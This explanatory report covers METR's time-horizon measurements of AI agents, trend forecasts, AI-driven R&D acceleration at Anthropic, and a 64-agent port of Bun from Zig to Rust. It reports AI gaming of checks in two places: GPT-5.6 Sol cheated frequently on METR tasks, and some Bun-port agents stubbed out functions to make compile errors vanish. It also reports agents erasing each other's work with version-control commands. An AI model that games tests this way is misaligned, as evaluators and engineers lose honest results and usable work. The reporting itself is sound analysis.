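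The stall was brief. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. That is about nine times the figure for Opus 4.5, although the Mythos figure comes from a newer task suite. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at the 50% and 80% success rates. The 80% horizon is the closer measure for forecasting when agents' work will pass review without correction, though people would still have to repair one task in five.

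### Two suites and one correction

The original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced it with version 1.1, which has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which accounted for a small part of the changes in the results.

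The same models got different time horizons on version 1.1 of METR's task suite than on version 1.0. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, so Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Anyone who compares an old model on version 1.0 with a new model on version 1.1 will count some of the effect of changing the tasks as progress.

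METR made a second change on 3 March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. All horizons below are for 50% success on version 1.1.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
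|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 min | 58–170 min | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3–66 h | After |
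| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 h | Beyond the suite's reliable range | After |

METR produces the intervals by recalculating each horizon many times from random samples of the tasks and runs. The intervals show how much each estimate might have changed if METR had drawn different tasks. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap heavily, but both models attempted the same tasks, so their order on this suite is more certain than the overlap suggests.

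### Running out of long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. For the strongest models of 2026, it had few longer tasks. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The data included only 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. By her count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

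With so few tasks, one or two results can move the horizon by hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

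The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for six of the 14 longest tasks in version 1.0, but for only five of the 31 in version 1.1, where the other 26 have estimated times. The published intervals come from resampling tasks and runs, so they don't account for an error that most of these estimates share. If people needed half as long as the experts estimated, a horizon based on these tasks would be about twice as long as it should be.

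METR acknowledged the shortage in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), noting that most of the original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less and that it had to build much longer ones. In May it added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The longer tasks arrived on 20 November 2026 with a new suite, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models. TH2's new tasks have estimated human times far above those in the earlier suites, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some are more open-ended, including judgement tasks on which models did worse than on coding. The new tasks extend the range of task lengths, but timing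 people on longer tasks costs more, so the problem of relying on estimated lengths is likely to remain.

The newest estimate for a named model is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If that means 40 hours, it is two and a half times the 16-hour limit of the previous suite. The figure is third-hand, rounded and given without an uncertainty interval, so it indicates only the likely scale of the latest horizons. It also comes from a new suite, so it isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

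### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with longer tasks, evaluators must still decide how to score an agent that breaks the rules. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. The model's 50% horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
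|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

A single task shows why the results can differ so much. Suppose an agent follows the rules in three of six runs, succeeding in two of them, and breaks the rules in the other three. Its success rate is 33% if the rule-breaking runs count as failures, 67% if METR leaves them out, and 83% if they count as successes. If the agent breaks the rules in all six runs, its success rate is 0% if they count as failures and 100% if they count as successes, and the task has no result if METR leaves them out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving these runs out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

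METR normally counts such runs as failures. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The rule suits a forecast of finished work, because an engineer can't use a result that only appears to meet the request. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that used a forbidden method might have succeeded with a permitted one. Counting the runs as successes overestimates that ability, because it credits the model with work it didn't do.

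METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgement relied partly on information from OpenAI, which also had to approve the post before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A developer could then lengthen a model's measured horizon by making it follow the rules more closely, without making it better at programming. Forecasters who use the standard figures should check how often a model cheated before they attribute a jump in its horizon to new ability.

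### Timing people who don't know the code

The people METR timed did not know the code beforehand, and may have spent much of their time learning what a project's own engineers already know. METR accepts that experienced staff would probably be faster. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Naam estimates that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. At that extreme, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 72 minutes of work by an engineer who knew the project well.

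The agent starts without that knowledge too, so the comparison with newcomers is fair. That comparison is less useful for predicting when agents could replace a team that has worked on the same product for years. If familiarity made people faster by the same factor on every task, correcting for it would lower all the horizons without changing their growth rate. But the factor is probably larger for a task in a big, old codebase than for a small new program, and if so, no single correction would work.

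In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which answers doubts about their competence but confirms that they were not typical engineers. If they worked faster than typical engineers, the recorded times underestimate how long an ordinary firm would need. Averaging only the successful attempts probably also shortens the times on hard tasks, because it leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time. Unfamiliar code biases the times in the opposite direction, and METR's published times don't show which effect is larger.

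### Tidy tasks

Every task METR used for the original trend had a clear goal and an automatic score. Witkin lists differences METR had identified between these tasks and real work: the tasks don't involve cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* adds that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. Developers can train models on the same kind of task that METR uses to test them.

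Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. METR also warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In a later study, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

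Those findings make an agent's horizon a weaker guide to whether it can do a job, but the measure is still useful. In the original paper, agents improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which suggests that the horizon tracks an ability that real work also needs. METR has since found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Software engineering is a mixture of such tasks, and an agent that can finish a well-specified program that would take a person 12 hours may fail at a vague request that would take an afternoon. Naam puts the 80% horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI at only about 16 minutes.

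## Extending the trend line and choosing its shape

A time horizon describes a single model. To forecast from a series of horizons, METR plots their logarithms against release date for record-setting models and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the frontier horizon's doubling time.

### Which models to include in the fit

A doubling time can be calculated from just two models. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in 32 months, which gives a doubling time of about 150 days. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 gives 113 days, and starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 gives about 190. Each horizon has a wide margin of error, which can be larger than the growth over a few months. Fitting a line through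 many models gives a steadier result because it depends less on any one model's estimate.

The estimated doubling time depends on which years the trend line covers. In January 2026, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting in 2019 uses more data but assumes that the rate has stayed the same since GPT-2, which could barely manage tasks of a few seconds. With a later start, the estimate reflects recent changes sooner, but one or two unusual models can distort it.

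The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days on the older suite and 131 on the newer one, which lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, making the line between them steeper. The fit since 2019 mixes the two suites, because its first three points (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) still come from the older one. Anyone who adds the November 2026 results of Kinniment and colleagues, which use the new TH2 suite, should first check how the same models score on TH2 and on the earlier tasks. METR's March 2026 correction matters less, since lowering the newest horizons by 20% would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

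It is hard to tell whether or when the trend sped up. In its original paper, METR found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. Less than a year later, the long-term and recent growth rates were very different, and Cotra had to choose between them for her January 2026 forecast. The long-term trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent doublings were faster.

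*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line follows almost automatically from METR's method. METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length, so solving one more long task raises a model's time horizon by a certain percentage rather than a certain number of minutes. METR also prefers to add models that are likely to set a record, and developers train on similar tasks. The objection explains why steady progress through the suite would look exponential, but not why progress was steady. If each further group of tasks had taken developers twice as long to solve as the one before, the line would have bent.

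### From 12 hours to a working month

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the 50% horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from a horizon h0 and a doubling time d, the wait until the horizon reaches H is

wait = d × log2(H / h0).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 3.8 doublings (log2(167/12)). The table also gives the dates for both ends of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6.

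| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Start at 12 h | Start at 5.3 h | Start at 66 h |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 | October 2028 | October 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | June 2027 | November 2027 | July 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 | April 2027 | June 2026 |

With a starting horizon of 12 hours, the choice of window changes the forecast date by 13 months. Uncertainty in the starting horizon changes it by about 10 months at the fastest growth rate and by two years at the slowest. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date is wrong by one doubling time, however distant the target is.

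The two sources of error are connected. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, growth up to that point was also slower than it appeared. A careful forecaster would therefore resample the tasks many times, recalculating every horizon and the trend line each time. They would also start from the fitted line instead of the latest record, since a record score is more likely than most to include some luck.

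Later results can narrow the range. With a 12-hour start, the three rates give horizons of about 25, 37 and 62 hours for early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's figure for Astra, about a work week (roughly 40 hours), is closest to the 37 hours predicted with the 131-day rate. With a 66-hour start, even the slowest rate would have put the horizon near 140 hours by then, so the dates in the last column look far too early. This is only a rough check because the Astra figure is imprecise.

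A forecast for 80% success would be later than one for 50%. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, a gap of 2.3 doublings. If that ratio holds, the 80% horizon would reach a working month about seven months after the 50% horizon does at the fastest rate, and 15 months after at the slowest.

### Steady, shortening and lengthening doublings

So far the doubling time has been constant, which makes growth exponential. If each doubling instead takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

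wait = d × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q).

The next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026, with a first doubling of 131 days.

| Shape | Working month (167 h) | Working year (2,000 h) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| Steady doublings | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | August 2027 | October 2029 |

The choice of shape moves the first date by only about four months, less than the choice of window does, but it moves the date for a working year by 21 months. A forecaster interested in long projects therefore has to choose a shape, and results over the next few months will provide little evidence about which choice was right.

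If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In this example, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, in September 2029. No machine could literally reach an infinite horizon, but the curve could describe an agent for which task length is no longer an obstacle.

According to METR's results page, an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to fit a logistic curve, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

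The superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, with its shortening doubling times, reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026, so the curve was early by only months. It had looked much further off in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter on tdo's post thought this was strong evidence against the curve, and the best model at the end of the year was still far below 4 hours. A single model can't establish the shape of a trend, but the gap closed much faster than it would have under steady growth.

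### What could bend the trend

The argument for steady doublings is based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run models. AI companies have increased training compute roughly three- to fourfold a year, and on the long trend time horizons grew 3.6-fold a year. If ability depends mainly on compute, and companies keep expanding compute at the same pace, horizons should keep doubling as they have. Companies can't multiply their spending every year indefinitely, so by the same reasoning horizons should grow more slowly once data centres and chips become too expensive.

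Reinforcement learning could cause an earlier slowdown. Developers at first used little of their training compute for it, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. Raising its share from 2% to 50% multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 25, even if the total stays the same. But the share can't pass 100%, so eventually reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. On this view, the fast doublings since 2024 were temporary. If 89-day doublings continue until the end of 2026 and 196-day doublings follow, the forecast for a working month moves by less than two weeks, but the forecast for a working year moves from November 2027 to December 2028.

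OpenAI's own data support part of this account. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and OpenAI has published this figure for its models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later training, including reinforcement learning. But pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2, so a second source of growth may be taking over as reinforcement learning slows. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

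The argument that doubling times will shorten depends on AI speeding up AI research. Better agents help researchers build the next model sooner, and that model helps even more. This loop sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next one. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a formal model of this question in a note for METR.

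Measuring how much faster agents make researchers is difficult. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He presents this as his own opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption that the code is as concise is doubtful because agents can easily write long code. Even doubling researchers' output would not double progress if they then had to wait longer for computers to run their experiments.

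### Extrapolating through the Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can also avoid the shortage of long tasks by using a broader measure, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI jointly estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale.

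Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five ECI points goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI has found that the best ECI score rises by about 15 points a year. Together, these figures imply about three doublings a year, or one every four months (about 122 days), which is close to METR's rate since 2023.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ECI scores and time horizons both rose steadily over the same years, so their ratio will be stable even if neither depends on the other. The four-month figure therefore partly restates METR's own trend. It is also sensitive to the ratio used. The doubling time is 3.2 months if time horizons double with every four ECI points, and 4.8 months if they double with every six.

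Using the ratio for newer models requires two further assumptions. The first is that a point near the top of the index represents the same improvement in coding as a point lower down, which may not hold because the latest gains may come from mathematics or science. The second is that the ratio holds for tasks much longer than those METR used to establish it. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest models can finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's older suite can't check estimates that high.

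One clear advantage of the index is that Epoch AI can score new models within weeks, without paying people to spend days on each new task, so a change in pace should show up sooner. The pace among public models has changed little since 2024. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. By late October, Astra's score was 169, level with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Comparing that 169 with the older figure for GPT-5 would add two points of apparent progress that may come only from rescoring.

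### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores might not show an acceleration that has begun inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, looked for one. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

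METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

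Unreleased models raised METR's estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR's includes newer models. A trend fitted only to public releases will reflect such changes late, and even later if a company holds a model back for safety reasons.

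METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. If 80% refers to the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times.

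Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions by itself. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project, and it was not confident in this finding.

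Outsiders can't check most of the argument. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to Zvi, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR wrote that the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

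Ord reads the published scores differently. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reports his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on the redacted evidence, not on these scores. Shlegeris describes METR's reasoning fairly, but he doesn't answer Ord's point about the published scores, which are the only evidence outsiders can see.

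Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's estimate. The company had set an early-warning threshold of two years of progress in one year, and in August it reported that it was still below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold. The filing does not independently confirm METR's estimate, because Anthropic and METR worked from much of the same data.

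### Catching up and spending more

When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its ability or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. Catching up doesn't move the frontier, so one company improving twice as fast isn't a reason to halve the doubling time for all models.

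The frontier can speed up when a faster company takes the lead, even if no company changes its own pace. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. This kind of acceleration ends when the faster company makes up nearly all of the total.

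Higher spending is another possible cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's on training compute, because companies also spend on staff, data, experiments and running their own agents.

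These explanations imply different curves. If AI's help caused most of the speed-up, each better model should shorten the next doubling, at least until researchers run short of computing power for experiments. If spending caused it, the faster pace will last only while budgets keep growing faster than they used to. The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it supports a central estimate of about four months per doubling for public models. It also makes three-month doublings more plausible than a return to six and a half months within the next year.

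## Working in codebases too large to read at once

The time horizons behind these forecasts come from self-contained tasks, but engineers spend much of their time changing programs that already exist, and many of those programs are too large for a model to take in at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of them. Bun is a toolkit that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In May 2026 it had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. At an assumed 10 tokens a line, that comes to

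535,496 × 10 ≈ 5.4 million tokens,

which is more than five times a context window of one million.

A window of that size holds at most 100,000 such lines, and fewer in practice because instructions, tool output and the model's own writing also take up space. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a test version of Claude Opus 4.6 offered about one million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 offered 400,000.

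### Why a larger window isn't enough

If a developer released a model with a context window of ten million tokens, all of Bun would fit in it. But the harness resends the accumulated text at every step, so an agent that made 200 tool calls with Bun in its context would process over a billion tokens. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but that would still be expensive for one bug fix.

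Accuracy also tends to fall as the input grows. *LongCodeBench* (2025) tested models on code from real GitHub projects, with inputs of up to a million tokens. As the inputs grew, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fell from 70.2% to 40% on questions about the code, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 29% to 3% on bug fixes. Both models are old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current agents would do. *LoCoBench* (2025), from Salesforce, covers more kinds of work, with 8,000 scenarios in ten programming languages and inputs of 10,000 to a million tokens. But its codebases are generated, so they may lack the old workarounds and half-finished changes that make real projects confusing.

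A model may also have to combine facts from many files. If a correct change depends on ten facts, and the model finds and uses each one 95% of the time, it will find and use all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), assuming the errors are independent. A larger context window lets the model see all ten facts at once but doesn't ensure that it connects them.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research with estimates as of March 2026, suggests that the harness becomes quite important once a task would naturally take up about a third of the model's context window.

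### Finding the right code

Most agents therefore read only the parts of a codebase that seem relevant, and the simplest way to find those is text search. An agent changing how Bun closes a network connection can search for "close". It may get thousands of matches and still miss a function that does the same job under another name.

Giving a model more files doesn't always help it. The original SWE-bench study used a standard text-search method to choose files for the model. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the necessary files that the search found from about 30% to 51%. But Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%, so the added irrelevant text seems to have hurt more than the extra necessary files helped.

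*SWE-agent* (2024) measured how an agent's performance changed when one tool at a time was removed or altered. With GPT-4 Turbo, the full harness solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks. Without its search tools it solved 15.7%, only seven fewer tasks. With a different search tool, which displayed matches one by one, it solved 12.0%, fewer than with no search tools, because the agent tended to go through every match. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines at a time reduced the score to 12.7%.

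Embedding retrieval searches for similar meaning instead of matching words. A program converts each piece of code and the agent's query into lists of numbers, then returns the pieces whose numbers are closest to the query's. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in November 2025 that embedding retrieval improved its agent's answers to questions about code by 12.5% on average. In a trial with users, making it available increased the share of the agent's code that stayed in the project by 0.3%, and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. These figures come from the company that sells the feature, but a larger gain in larger projects is plausible because search matters more when there is more code to search. Embedding retrieval can miss related code, since two pieces of code can depend on each other without being similar.

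A dependency map addresses that problem by recording which parts of the code use which others. The RepoMap in Aider, an open-source coding agent, lists the project's functions and classes, ranks them by how much other code refers to them, and sends the model the top of the list, by default about 1,000 tokens. *CodePlan* (2023), from Microsoft, uses such a map to plan edits. After each change, it finds other code the change might affect and adds that code to the list of work. With this planning, five of six repositories passed their checks, which included building without errors, while none passed with similar information but no planning. Six repositories is a small sample. A map also contains only the links a program can detect. If two programs communicate through a file, for example, changing the file's format in one breaks the other, but the map doesn't record that link.

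### Keeping track of long work

An agent also has to remember what it has already found. Compaction, which shortens the history, can lose a detail that matters later. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared summarizing the history with a cruder method, hiding only old tool output. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent using the Qwen3-Coder model solved 53.8% of tasks with its full history and 54.8% with old output hidden, at about half the cost. Summarizing did no better. These tasks are short, though, so an agent rarely needs something it saw hours earlier.

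Agents can instead keep notes in files for each new session to read. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) studied 408 runs across six real repositories, in which an agent read code without changing it and carried its memories, bookmarks and conclusions from one step to the next. Some runs put pressure on the agent's budget, and others discouraged it from relying on prior knowledge. The runs differed in where the agent looked, how closely it tied its claims to the code, and when it stopped. Knowing when to stop is a particular problem with notes, because no test shows that an agent has read enough, and a wrong conclusion in the notes misleads the agent in every later session.

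The remaining option is to divide the work so that each agent handles only a small part of the codebase. This avoids the context window limit if the parts are fairly independent, but agents may make incompatible choices or overwrite each other's changes. The port of Bun used nearly all of these methods on a program too large for any agent's context.

### How 64 agents ported Bun

Most of the details about the port come from Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code, so he and the company had a commercial interest in the port's success.

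Sumner wanted to leave Zig because it requires programmers to release memory by hand, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory when they got this wrong. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need a year to port it to Rust, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. Instead, he did it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 between 3 and 14 May 2026.

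The architecture was to stay the same, with each Zig file becoming a Rust file that did the same thing. He first spent three hours discussing with the model how to translate common Zig patterns, and the model turned the discussion into a guide. The guide was about 600 lines long, according to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Agents then went through the codebase to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and recorded the answers in a second file. Every later agent could follow these two files without reading the rest of Bun.

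After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, they were using version-control commands that set aside or erased each other's work. He banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the repository. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. He ran about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop that gave out tasks, collected the results and sent them for review. One agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the proposed change but not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

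At first none of the code worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness saved to a file and divided among the agents. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with empty ones, so the code compiled but was useless. Sumner stopped this by adding a rule that the reviewers must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

Bun's test suite then became the main check. The developers had written it in TypeScript rather than Zig, so it could test either version. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

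The port used 690 million output tokens and about 78 billion input tokens, enough input to read the original Zig code about 14,500 times. The provider had already processed 92% of the input. Sumner puts the cost at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that this doesn't seem to include the cost of the computers that ran the tests.

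People wrote almost none of the Rust code, but Sumner chose the strategy, watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, read many files alongside the originals, and checked that the tests were really running. When agents repeatedly made the same mistake, he changed their instructions rather than the code. He had written the first version of Bun, so he knew what to look for. Gergely considers this combination of expertise and tests necessary for repeating the result, and few companies could supply it.

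### What the tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line inside a check also added a file to the list that Bun's development server reloads. Zig ran that line in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent removes the whole check from the version that users receive, so the file was added only in the developers' own version.

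Another fault occurred even though an agent had left an accurate note. The agent had used 64 as a placeholder for a storage size and commented that a later stage should supply the real value, but nobody acted on the comment. The placeholder reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit.

Bun was ported to Rust for memory safety, but some memory-safety problems remained. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a report, filed within days of the merge, that code Rust labels as safe could keep references to memory the program had already released. The reporter had used Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and detects operations with unpredictable results. The proposed fix marked the function involved as unsafe, which makes its callers responsible for using it correctly. Developers have since run Miri on a growing part of Bun.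 According to Rust's documentation, Miri checks only the runs it executes, so a clean result doesn't prove the code is sound.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects more generally in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), asking why the test suite had let so many bugs into the old code if it was good enough to validate a million lines of new code. Sumner's figures partly support him, because the new version fixes 128 bugs that the old one had while passing its tests. But because the rewrite was a port, the reviewers could also check each new file against the original code. The tests only had to catch errors that this comparison missed, and most of the known faults are of that kind.

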